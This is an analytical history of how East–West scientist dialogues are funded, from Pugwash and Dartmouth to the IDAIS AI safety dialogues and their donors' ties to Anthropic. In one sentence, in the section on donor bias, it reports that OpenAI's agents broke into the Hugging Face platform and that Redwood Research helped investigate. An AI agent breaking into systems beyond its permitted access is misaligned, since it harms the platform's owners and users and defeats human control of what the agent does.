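| Packard | 2026 | $150,000 | 12 months | Core support for IDAIS |

Packard's "core support for IDAIS" is limited to one dialogue series but apparently not to one meeting, so SAIF could use it to pay the people who prepare the next dialogue.

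### Is that enough?

Only $950,000 of the $2.1 million is explicitly for the dialogues. Going by the rough, illustrative budget at the start of this history, Packard's 2025 grant would have paid for the four-day meeting with about $37,000 left over, and its 2026 grant would have covered 57 per cent of the cost.

The real meetings are similar in scale to the imaginary one. According to the lists published by IDAIS, 19 people signed the Oxford statement in 2023 and 32 signed the Shanghai statement in 2025. These numbers are only a rough guide to attendance, since Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended in 2025 but is not on the list. SAIF has also grown. Heide was the only signatory from its staff in 2023, but a year later he and three colleagues were on the Venice list, the same number as the imaginary dialogue's staff.

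At the budget's prices, five meetings and two and a half years of overheads would cost about $3.2 million. The known grants would cover two-thirds of this. SAIF may spend less than the budget assumes, or its hosts may have paid much of the cost. SAIF may also have had other donors, particularly in 2023, when any gift would have gone through FAR.AI. None of the five grants is specifically for the Ditchley Park meeting, which started the series, so it is unclear who paid for it.

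IDAIS is better funded than American Pugwash was, but its known income comes from fewer donors. Coefficient Giving accounts for 55 per cent of it, Tallinn for 24 per cent and Packard for 21 per cent. In September 1962, the largest gift that Rubinson lists for the American Pugwash group made up only 14 per cent of its cash in hand. The group was always short of money, but it could have survived losing any one of its donors that autumn. SAIF would probably have to lay off staff if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

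### What the Chinese partners contribute

All the known grants went to an American charity. The Chinese partners' share of the costs appears in none of them, just as the Soviet Academy's travel spending never appeared in Feld's accounts.

The partners provided some of the participants. Three of the 32 signatories in Shanghai were from the Qi Zhi Institute and two were from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The partners probably provided introductions as well. After both meetings in China, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, which a small American nonprofit would have struggled to arrange alone. Such access may be worth more to a dialogue than free rooms and meals, and SAIF could not have bought it with a larger grant.

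Yao founded the Qi Zhi Institute, one of several research institutes he set up between 2018 and 2020, according to Tsinghua University. Shanghai classifies it as a "new-type" research institution, a category for bodies that operate more flexibly than traditional state institutes. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission promises long-term funding to such institutions that take on strategic tasks. It also evaluates the privately founded ones on its register (27 in 2024) and subsidises the best performers.

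Qi Zhi also has commercial ties. It works with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto on subjects such as private computing and self-driving, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's report for the following year. So its income very likely mixes public and company money, in undisclosed proportions. Huawei and Tencent both develop large AI models, so Qi Zhi might have to turn some of this work away if it had to keep to FAR.AI's limit on income from AI developers.

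The same report describes stable support for three to five years at a time under the city's scheme, while Packard's grants to SAIF last one year. Qi Zhi may not receive the longer funding, but the difference resembles the one between the Soviet and American delegations to Pugwash. The Chinese side also shares the Soviet side's weakness, because a Shanghai institute has few other possible funders if the authorities lose interest in a dialogue.

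The other two Chinese partners, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also have government backing. A Western donor to IDAIS therefore funds one side of a dialogue whose other side depends on the Chinese state. This is not necessarily a defect, because the scientists want Chinese officials to listen to them, and officials are more likely to listen to institutes they already fund.

### The other dialogues

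In London, the IDAIS scientists asked governments to fund safety research over the long term. Some governments already support international work of this kind. In July 2026 a public body in Singapore published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a Singapore AI Safety Institute paper in which an international group of contributors set out what researchers should work on. The institute's executive director, Kwok-Yan Lam, had signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice.

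Much like Austria in 1958, Singapore is a small state on good terms with both rivals. A Singaporean public institute put its name to the document, so the sponsor is easier to identify than in most private dialogues, even without a published budget.

The old foundations, Ford, MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation, are not among the known IDAIS donors. The Carnegie Endowment, a separate organization that was once a small donor to American Pugwash, now takes part in dialogues more directly. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement. One of its fellows, Scott Singer, convenes Track II meetings, according to the author's note to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

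A dialogue run by a large institute is hard to trace to a donor, because the institute can pay for it out of general income and it need not be named in any grant. A gift from Ford or MacArthur to such an institute could help fund a dialogue that neither foundation had considered.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, has run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, brings Chinese and foreign experts together. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. INHR, a nonprofit, has organised talks on military AI with Chinese experts. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, has held meetings between Chinese experts and researchers from Western AI companies.

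It is much less clear who pays for these four than who pays for IDAIS. None of the organisers is on the 2024 list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's committee, but that rules out very little because the list covers only one donor and one year. Company researchers have attended the Shaikh Group's meetings, but a company can send an employee, and even buy the plane ticket, without paying for anybody else.

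Secrecy about the participants is easier to defend than secrecy about the donor. A Chinese scientist may get into trouble at home if a newspaper prints what they said, but naming the donor would reveal nothing about the discussion. Donors may have their own reasons for staying anonymous, and an organiser may worry that a well-known name will scare one side away. But the participants, at least, need to know who is paying, because they will have to answer for the funding if the donor's name comes out later.

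### Sixty years of sums

The table below compares the main Cold War figures with the IDAIS grants, in 2026 dollars. It uses the same assumed price index for 2026 as before and treats Coefficient Giving's two grants as if both dated from 2024.

| Money | Sum at the time | In 2026 dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaton, 1958 | $10,000 | $114,000 | American travel to the conference in Austria |
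| US Pugwash's yearly target, 1963 | $50,000 | $530,000 | One national group's costs |
| Ford's support for US Pugwash, per year, mid-1960s | About $20,000 | About $210,000 | The same group's costs |
| Tallinn, 2024 | $500,000 | $526,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Coefficient Giving, two grants | $1,167,513 | About $1,230,000 | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Packard, 2025 | $300,000 | $307,000 | IDAIS |
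| Packard, 2026 | $150,000 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

Tallinn's one gift was worth almost exactly what the American Pugwash group wanted for a year in 1963. Packard's smaller grant exceeds Eaton's gift but is somewhat less than Ford's yearly support.

The rows cover different periods. Ford's support and the Pugwash target are yearly figures, and Packard's grants last a year each, but Tallinn's and Coefficient Giving's grants have no published term. If Coefficient Giving meant its money to last three years, it was giving about $410,000 a year, twice what Ford gave Feld's group but less than that group's target.

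They also pay for different things. The American Pugwash group was one national group among several, while SAIF runs a whole series and employs the people who organise it, so it needs more money. A fairer comparison would count the annual spending of all the Pugwash groups, their hosts and the London office, but that total is not available.

Eaton's row is the most misleading, because the $10,000 is the only part of his 1958 giving that has a figure. The row omits the Lac Beauport conference and the work of his secretaries in Cleveland. Ford's row also omits SADS. The Chinese institutes' contributions to IDAIS are missing because, as with the work of Eaton's secretaries, nobody has published what they cost.

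## Do sponsors influence what a dialogue discusses and who attends?

Sponsors influence dialogues, mostly before anyone meets. A donor seldom has to interfere with an agenda because it has already chosen which proposals to fund, and applicants have often guessed what it wants. The best evidence comes from research on nuclear weapons rather than from dialogues, because scholars sometimes write about their dealings with funders, while organisers of private meetings hardly ever publish rejected proposals or early drafts of agendas.

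### Choosing the subject

Catherine Kelleher and Judith Reppy ran a project on abolishing nuclear weapons, an idea then known as Global Zero. The Carnegie Corporation paid for its start, and they organised a course in the Italian Alps and published a book. In 2015 they applied to the MacArthur Foundation for money to continue. According to Evangelista, the foundation's staff told them to change their focus from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers".

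A project on disarmament covers how states could give up their last weapons and how anyone would check. A project on stability at low numbers covers how small arsenals could deter an attack without tempting anyone to strike first, on the assumption that states keep some weapons. If either were a dialogue, changing the title would also change who was invited, since a campaigner for abolition has little to contribute to a discussion of how to keep a few hundred warheads.

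Evangelista concludes that MacArthur could not imagine a world without nuclear weapons. He is a colleague of Reppy's at Cornell and cites her and Kelleher's own account, so his version is good evidence of what the staff said but poor evidence of their reasons. The staff may simply have wanted proposals that fitted the $100 million nuclear programme MacArthur was starting at the time.

A funder can also choose which countries a dialogue involves. In 2014 the Carnegie Corporation's support for Track II talks focused on Iran and North Korea, according to Open Philanthropy's published notes of a conversation with Carl Robichaud, who worked on Carnegie's nuclear grants. The same notes describe nuclear issues as underfunded, so scientists who wanted to talk to other countries had few other foundations to ask.

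Egeland and Pelopidas looked beyond single cases like these in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. They surveyed the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers. All 45 institutions acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear arms, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst said a major funder had intervened and got a whole project cancelled. Another way to exert influence is to choose what gets studied, and one interviewee said that whoever controls the questions doesn't need to provide the answers. Egeland and Pelopidas think donors matter most when they decide which topics and institutes get any money.

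They admit that their evidence has gaps. Most think tanks do not publish the size of each donation, so nobody can check whether larger gifts bring more influence. The donors were also governments and arms companies, which have a more obvious interest in nuclear weapons than Carnegie or MacArthur had.

### Guessing what the donor wants

Most of the analysts in the same study said they had toned down arguments or avoided topics so as not to offend a funder. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare donors away. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems admitted having little interest in the research it paid for. The company wanted to improve its brand and hoped the recipients would hesitate to say anything that might harm it.

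When people don't write a proposal because they expect a funder to refuse it, the funder's influence leaves no record. Almost the only possible evidence is their own admissions, and the people who made these admissions had good reason to keep quiet. *No such thing as a free donation?*, the academic version of the study, concludes that such funding has "real effects on intellectual freedom". No one seems to have asked the organisers of scientist dialogues the same questions.

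### Conditions on the gift

The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for Evangelista's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya. Its programme officer, Nadia Schadlow, asked him not to acknowledge the support, but he had thanked the foundation in an article before he learned of the rule. Evangelista half-seriously calls this arrangement a kind of secret funding. He received the money and the story doesn't flatter him, so there is little reason to doubt it. He doesn't report any attempt to change what he wrote. The same condition would do more damage in a dialogue, because it would hide the sponsor from the foreign guests as well as from readers.

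Money from the Koch foundations caused an open argument. Charles and David Koch made their fortune from Koch Industries, which is mainly in oil and mining, and they opposed American military ventures abroad, partly because wars make governments grow. Between 2015 and 2019 their foundations spent about $25 million on university centres for international security. They offered to support Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, because they admired her work on the fiscal burden of military spending, so they didn't need to attach conditions to the offer.

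Kreps suggested using her contacts to seek a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation for Cornell's peace institute, Frank Long's old programme. Reppy, after whom the institute is now named, replied in effect "over my dead body". She quoted Long's saying that "those who lie down with dogs wake up with fleas". Long had been willing to take money from fortunes that had harmed society, but only after the founders had died. Both Kochs were still alive, and Reppy thought their companies were still doing harm. The steering committee sided with her. Some members also worried about the foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions to its gifts. Others had heard that its representatives took part in the seminars it paid for, but members disagreed about whether that was bad, since the representatives might learn something.

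Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from Koch in 2017. Steven Miller of Harvard's arms control centre told Evangelista that if Harvard's scholars refused the money, it would go to others who might be less competent or less scrupulous.

Miller's argument would justify taking almost anyone's money, because there is always somebody less scrupulous. But he is right that one university's refusal does little to reduce a donor's influence on a field if the next university accepts the money. Cornell's committee was protecting Cornell. Long's rule is easy to apply, and Cornell's Ford grant passed it, since Henry and Edsel Ford had been dead for more than 25 years by 1973. However, the rule doesn't account for a foundation's staff. John and Catherine MacArthur were also long dead when their foundation's employees told Reppy to change her subject.

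### Picking people, lending staff and turning up

Evidence from the dialogues themselves is older and patchier. In the clearest case of a funder trying to pick people, the Ford Foundation apparently tried to have Paul Doty replace Eugene Rabinowitch as head of American Pugwash, but Rabinowitch is the only source for this.

The evidence about borrowed staff is stronger. Eaton's office prepared the Baden proceedings, and the introduction described him as the founder of Pugwash. FAR.AI was the first host of IDAIS, and its chief executive signed the early IDAIS statements. He is an AI safety researcher and might have been invited anyway, but an organisation that hosts the organisers can get its people invited more easily than most.

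Ford officers certainly took part in the first Dartmouth Conference, but nobody has shown what effect they had. The reports about Koch representatives at seminars are hearsay. Attending is the easiest for participants to see of all the ways a sponsor might influence a dialogue, and there is the least evidence that it has done harm.

### When private money was the government's

The Congress for Cultural Freedom was an anti-communist organisation that ran conferences, art exhibitions and academic exchanges in the 1950s and 1960s. Like the early dialogues, it was part of private efforts at East–West persuasion, but it aimed more at Europe's non-communist left than at Soviet scientists. The Ford Foundation was one of its main supporters, according to Transatlantic Perspectives' *Ford Foundation*, a history published by the German Historical Institute.

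Richard Bissell, a Ford Foundation consultant who later became special assistant to the CIA's director, and John McCloy, the foundation's chairman, arranged a series of transactions between the foundation and the CIA. Ford money went into front organisations that the CIA had set up, and CIA money passed through Ford's channels. The *New York Times* exposed the arrangement in the late 1960s. Several long-standing supporters resigned, including the poet Stephen Spender, who edited *Encounter*, one of the magazines involved.

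Ford was funding SADS when the articles appeared, although the revelations did not concern the scientist dialogues and do not show that the CIA paid for any. Shepard Stone, who had helped plan the Dartmouth meeting, belonged to the same influential circle at the foundation as Bissell and McCloy, though Transatlantic Perspectives does not connect him with the transactions. A Soviet official who read about the Congress could reasonably have wondered whether CIA money was behind Ford's other grants. A denial from Ford would not have settled the question, because a foundation hiding CIA money would also have denied it.

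A participant who hears that funding is "private" learns who made the payment, but not necessarily where the money came from. American scientists who said truthfully that they had taken only foundation money might still have been wrong about its source. The Soviet delegations had less to lose from such a scandal because they had no reputation for independence.

### What the AI donors own

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. In its announcement, Anthropic also named Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the investors. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei had approached Tallinn at the beginning of that year, and the investment has since made Tallinn a billionaire. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan (2026)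 reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell towards $1 trillion.

Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman confirmed this to the *New York Times* but would not name the nonprofit, according to the article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The transfer removes the simplest motive for bias, personal gain. But outsiders don't know who now controls the shares, whether the proceeds will pay for AI grants, or whether Coefficient Giving's two grants to SAIF came before or after the transfer.

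Anthropic did not name the Packard Foundation among its investors in 2021. The foundation's endowment may well hold technology shares, as most large endowments do, but that would be a much weaker connection than leading a company's first big investment round.

If Moskovitz and Tuna funded the Coefficient Giving grants, as seems very likely, nearly four-fifths of IDAIS's and SAIF's known income came from early investors in Anthropic. A strict international limit on AI development could easily change Anthropic's share price. The Cold War donors offer no close parallel. Eaton's politics embarrassed the Pugwash scientists, but a test ban would hardly have affected his railway's share price.

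### Company money in the same pool

The AI Safety Fund combines money from philanthropists and AI companies. It began in October 2023 and has a little over $10 million for research on the safety and security of advanced AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four contributed to the fund, as did Tallinn, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

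An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian, an outside organisation. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum is the companies' own association, so it now manages money for independent research on its members' products. Nothing suggests that the companies planned this, and the Forum could still find another administrator.

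The fund pays for research rather than dialogues, and none of the known IDAIS grants came from it. But it became one of FAR.AI's principal supporters in 2025, after SAIF had left, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

### Do these donors bias the talks?

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* presents the critics' case as it applies to AI safety charities in general. It quotes one commenter who expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", funding groups that evaluate models or propose workable rules and passing over groups that want to stop development. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But she is a disappointed applicant, and a grantmaker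 can have many reasons for turning down a campaign.

Shared beliefs are a more plausible source of sponsor influence than a wish to protect an investment. The donors, the charities and many of Anthropic's staff come from the same movement, effective altruism, which tries to work out where a donation does the most good. They know each other and worry about the same things. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed Pugwash's finances in 2019, co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A dialogue funded from this circle might focus on future catastrophes and neglect surveillance or lost jobs because everyone involved thinks catastrophes matter most.

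In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that one would not necessarily want AI companies to regulate themselves. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. The grant shows that Coefficient's donors pay for scrutiny of AI companies, but it is a poor test of whether they would pay for scrutiny of Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

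Moskovitz's own words are better evidence in the donors' favour. On the day of the listing, the *New York Times* quoted him as saying that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". Transformer printed Elmore's accusation even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is also a small piece of evidence for the donors. Some well-known safety researchers broke with Anthropic before it went public. One of them, Steven Adler, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The movement clearly contains people who will criticise Anthropic, though Adler's remark doesn't show who pays them.

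IDAIS's published positions fit the charge about risks better than the charge about firms. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* refers to reducing "catastrophic risks" and to "extreme risks from AI", and the joint statements mostly cover those subjects. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had publicly warned about extreme risks before they convened the first meeting. The donors may have found scientists who already agreed with them, much as the Kochs found Kreps. Even if nobody had to change their mind, the donors still helped decide which scientists got a dialogue and which subjects it covered.

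The scientists have asked for things that would cost every leading developer money, including Anthropic. At the first meeting they called for independent audits and for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing they said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That applies directly to the kind of research that more than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public.

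A sceptic could answer that a company might meet the Beijing demand by approving each step itself, that a rich company can afford audits better than a new competitor can, and that neither statement asks for the general halt PauseAI wants. These are fair points, but many scientists with no connection to the donors also prefer rules to a halt, and nothing in the statements favours Anthropic over its rivals. The organisers have not published which topics and guests they considered and dropped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the donors narrowed the range of subjects.

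### Which safeguards work?

Organisers are usually advised to have several donors. FAR.AI says its diverse funding helps it stay independent, and it named five principal supporters for 2025, but some of their money comes from the same sources. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences is listed under its own name and also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. An organiser who wants protection from any one donor therefore needs to check whose money is behind each fund.

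According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, much of the next wave of money for examining AI companies will come from shares in those companies, so the budget would shrink if the shares fell. Coefficient Giving has drawn mostly on Moskovitz's Facebook wealth so far. It has acknowledged that it provides a large share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to join in and correct its blind spots.

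Disclosure takes little effort and could start before a gift arrives. The competition scholar Giorgio Monti told ProMarket that his research centre lists the funders of each project and gives sponsors its independence policy before they sign. A dialogue could do the same for each meeting. But all 45 think tanks in the nuclear study acknowledged their donors, and analysts still censored themselves. Disclosure mainly helps outsiders decide how much to trust the results. An AI dialogue would also have to disclose its funders' shareholdings, because a list of grants would show Tallinn's gift but not his stake in Anthropic.

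Core support avoids the problem Reppy and Kelleher had, because the funder has no project title to rewrite. But the protection lasts only as long as the grant. When Packard's year of core support ends, SAIF has to ask again and may start guessing what the foundation would like to hear.

A separate programme committee that excludes the sponsor protects the agenda and the guest list. The Pugwash scientists controlled both even while Eaton was paying for everything, although they could not control what he told the newspapers. A committee of participants is also likely to last longer than an outside administrator. The AI Safety Fund, for example, lost its administrator when Meridian closed.

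Barring donors from the meetings does little to limit their influence, since most of it comes earlier. A ban can also exclude useful people, and would have kept MacArthur's Ruth Adams, a Pugwash veteran, out of the Gmunden meeting. The main benefit is that participants may speak more freely when nobody in the room will decide on their next grant.

Some organisations refuse or limit money from certain donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says in *Our funding* that it accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations, which leaves room for smaller sums. Pelopidas's research programme in Paris turns down money from both the nuclear weapons industry and anti-nuclear activists, and is partly funded by a European Research Council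 grant. Public money works for a university, but it would raise the old suspicion that a dialogue serves the government funding it.

None of these rules, as written, would clearly stop a dialogue from taking money from a private investor in an AI company. A rule that barred such money would have cost SAIF almost $1.7 million of the $2.1 million it is known to have received.

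## What happens to a dialogue when its funder leaves?

SADS, the small private forum that Doty had spent a decade building, stopped meeting when its Ford grant ran out in 1975. American and Soviet scientists still met at Pugwash and Dartmouth, but the next series of that kind, the National Academy of Sciences' talks with the Soviet Academy, did not begin until June 1981.

A gap like this harms a dialogue more than it would most charities, because part of what a dialogue produces is acquaintance among its participants. They need several meetings before they speak frankly, and they remember which proposals the other side has already rejected. The Kettering Foundation, Dartmouth's main sponsor after Ford, argues in *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations* that relations between old enemies are so unpredictable that only "persistent, continuous engagement" produces anything useful.

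Continuity also helps in a crisis, when there is no time to find participants and win their trust. In 1993 a team of Americans and Russians from the Dartmouth Conference used its methods to start talks between the sides in Tajikistan's civil war. Several participants later joined the UN-sponsored peace negotiations, according to the Sustained Dialogue Institute's *International Work*. That is the organiser's own account, but a new group could hardly have moved so fast. In about 2017 the conference's American members met the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov in Moscow. The Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre on Russia, described him as one of the few officials still keeping the two governments in contact.

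Foundations know all this but still leave, sometimes because a new president has other interests, the danger seems to have passed, or the board decides that its strategy has failed.

### Ford's permanent gift to Cornell

The Ford Foundation tried to protect Cornell's Peace Studies Program from the effects of losing its funder. In 1978, as the first five-year grant was ending, it offered $500,000 towards a permanent endowment. In return, Cornell had to add $250,000 and give the programme $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income, raising that sum as the university's own budget grew. At a spending rate of four per cent, the $750,000 endowment would yield $30,000 a year, so the extra payment would have doubled the programme's income. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, also promised to seek more endowment than Ford had asked for.

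Cornell never made the yearly payments, according to Evangelista. Judith Reppy discovered the commitment, and in 1983 a Cornell vice-president suggested in a draft memo that the university might be "delinquent" on Rhodes's promise too. Later attempts to get the administration to acknowledge its obligations also failed. The university's centre for international studies has provided some office space and administrative help, but less and less of both. Evangelista belongs to the programme that lost the money, though he quotes both Ford's letter and the memo. Adjusted only for inflation, the $30,000 would have been nearly $150,000 by 2025.

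Ford could have asked for its endowment back, but it never enforced the agreement. Bundy left the foundation in 1979, and by the early 1990s Ford had turned to social justice and education in the United States. Evangelista thinks foundations lose the will to enforce such terms as their interests change and their staff forget what was agreed.

At the same time, Ford turned its grant to Harvard's arms control centre into an endowment. That centre did better, with a simpler arrangement. Harvard provided no matching money but gave the centre permanent offices in its new school of government, which the centre still occupies. A university can quietly skip a yearly payment much more easily than it can evict a research centre. In 1997 the Belfer family endowed the centre again.

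### Leaving after the Cold War

Carnegie and MacArthur had begun their nuclear programmes when the superpowers were barely talking. By the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, and private support for university research on security shrank sharply. MacArthur stayed in the field but broadened its programme to include sustainability, migration and refugees, and eventually ended its general support for Cornell's programme.

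The John Merck Fund, one of the smaller donors of the 1980s, closed its disarmament programme in 2001 after making 482 grants totalling $16.5 million. The fund says the grantees' work had impressed its board, but the board concluded that a foundation of its size could achieve more by working on the environment than by trying to influence governments' nuclear policies.

For five more years, the fund's environmental programme supported local groups that campaigned against nuclear weapons plants. These groups had been drawing attention to polluted groundwater, so they fitted the new programme. The organisers of a scientist dialogue would have found it much harder to present their work as an environmental project.

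### Carnegie's final grants

The Carnegie Corporation of New York twice announced a final grant for the same Dartmouth Conference task force on US-Russia relations. The grants went to the International Institute for Sustained Dialogue, which administered the conference. The wording and terms below come from Carnegie's *International Institute for Sustained Dialogue*, and the sums come from Carnegie's separate list.

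| Date | Sum | Term | Carnegie's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | $200,000 | 25 months | "One-time funding" for the task force |
| June 2011 | $200,000 | 24 months | "Final grant" for the task force |
| March 2014 | $200,000 | 34 months | "Final grant" for the task force |
| September 2017 | $200,000 | 24 months | A project on American views of Russia |

The task force therefore got three times as much as Carnegie first offered, but the extra money was hard to plan for. An organiser who believed the label in 2011 would have let staff go in 2013, about nine months before the next grant. If the organiser had then learned to ignore the label, they would have been unprepared in 2017, when Carnegie paid for a different project.

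Carnegie dated its second "final" grant 6 March 2014, while Russia was seizing Crimea. It had probably decided on the grant earlier, but the timing shows why a funder might regret promising to leave.

### Kettering and Dartmouth

Dartmouth could withstand Carnegie's changes of mind because Kettering had sustained the American side since about 1970. Kettering is an operating foundation and ran the conference as one of its own programmes, so the conference did not have to apply for renewal every two years. Harold Saunders, a former assistant secretary of state who helped lead the conference, was also Kettering's director of international affairs.

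Kettering could also be patient because it treated the conference as research into how citizens of hostile countries can talk to each other, and could learn even from a meeting that had no effect on diplomacy. By mid-2015 the conference had held 142 three-day discussions, or about five every two years since 1960. In Defense One's *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (2016), a participant in the 146th discussion, held in October 2016, called the conference one of the few unofficial dialogues left between the United States and Russia.

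This arrangement makes a dialogue depend on one foundation. If Kettering's board lost interest, the organisers could not simply take the programme elsewhere, because some of them were the foundation's employees. Kettering still described itself as responsible for the American side 60 years after the conference began. It is unclear whether the conference has met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which would have been a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money.

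### MacArthur's big bet

In 2015 MacArthur decided to concentrate on a few "big bets", each with a time limit. The nuclear bet was meant to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. The foundation hoped for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

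From October 2014 to June 2020, MacArthur's nuclear programme made 228 grants totalling $100.8 million to 88 organisations. In *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), Gienapp, Chew and colleagues evaluated the programme for ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur had hired. They describe three kinds of work: developing policy ideas, bringing people from different countries together, and training specialists.

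The 2016 American election disrupted MacArthur's plan because President Trump was sceptical of the agreements it wanted to build on. In 2017 the foundation's board put more money into defending those agreements and dropped some older work, including grants on security between India and Pakistan. But it kept the same approach and expected results, even though the evaluators thought the opportunities for real change were shrinking.

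The evaluators interviewed grantees and officials, surveyed other funders and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They graded results as "transformative" if they improved the situation, "stabilizing" if they kept it from getting worse, and "palliative" if they slowed a decline.

Most of the dialogues received the lowest grade. While the American and Russian governments were not holding nuclear talks, MacArthur's grantees brought together former officials and military officers from both countries. They arranged one of these meetings at the request of a representative of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Meetings with Iranians and North Koreans sometimes included unofficial questions from the US government.

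Gienapp and colleagues concluded that the talks had kept communication channels open but had not made official dialogue more productive. During the programme, the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty on medium-range missiles, and decided to leave the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. One grantee said MacArthur had understood that "a slow death" of the Iran deal was better than a quick one.

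Overall, the evaluators found "not a clear line of sight" from the programme's early results to its goals for 2025 and 2030. They suggested that this could be due to the difficult political environment, data too thin to show the programme's effects, or gaps in MacArthur's reasoning about how small gains would lead to large ones.

### From a missed target to an exit

At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work altogether, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It announced the change in February 2021, according to its *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*. It explained that it could not see a way to reach the big bet's goal in time.

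The evaluation is good evidence that the goal was out of reach, but weak evidence for leaving the field. In its own summary, the MacArthur Foundation warns that the evaluators did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' efforts in general, and calls any broader use of the findings "a misuse of this report". It also lists opportunities for further work, such as helping civil society groups support diplomacy.

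The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, found the decision "puzzling" for this reason and asked, in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, why MacArthur had not chosen a more realistic nuclear goal. The association was hardly neutral, since it expected the decision to complicate its own work, but MacArthur does not seem to have given a full answer. Staff changes may partly explain the decision. John Palfrey became president in 2019, and the head of the nuclear programme, its most obvious defender, left for another foundation in 2020.

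MacArthur left considerately by the standards of foundations, setting aside another $30 million for a three-year "capstone" programme. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that $9.2 million of the first $21.3 million went to six organisations to continue nuclear dialogue. "Dialogue" is a loose description, because the six included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. MacArthur describes this part of the capstone as flexible support for "anchor organizations".

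The MacArthur Foundation ended its Nuclear Challenges programme in 2024. Russia had invaded Ukraine about a year into the programme's capstone, but the foundation kept to its timetable. It acknowledges in its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* that the programme "ended at a sensitive moment".

### How large a hole did it leave?

According to Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), private donors were giving about $47 million a year to nuclear work, and just under a third of it, about $15 million, came from MacArthur. People in the field also repeated a higher figure, about 45 per cent, as MacArthur's own estimate. The difference may come from the years covered, since MacArthur's share grew during the programme and Toma's figure is an average from 2014 onwards.

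The loss affected some groups more than others, because some had several large donors while others had little besides MacArthur. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, lost its largest grant, $335,000 a year. Its contacts at MacArthur told it of the decision only in late spring, months after the February announcement.

Toma, who then led an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". But Toma was also trying to persuade new donors to enter the field. Toma expected the yearly funding gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear work. MacArthur's final evaluation found that many of the core organisations had made progress in finding new funding. However, MacArthur had reason to take a hopeful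 view, and "progress" could mean anything from winning one new grant to replacing all the lost funding.

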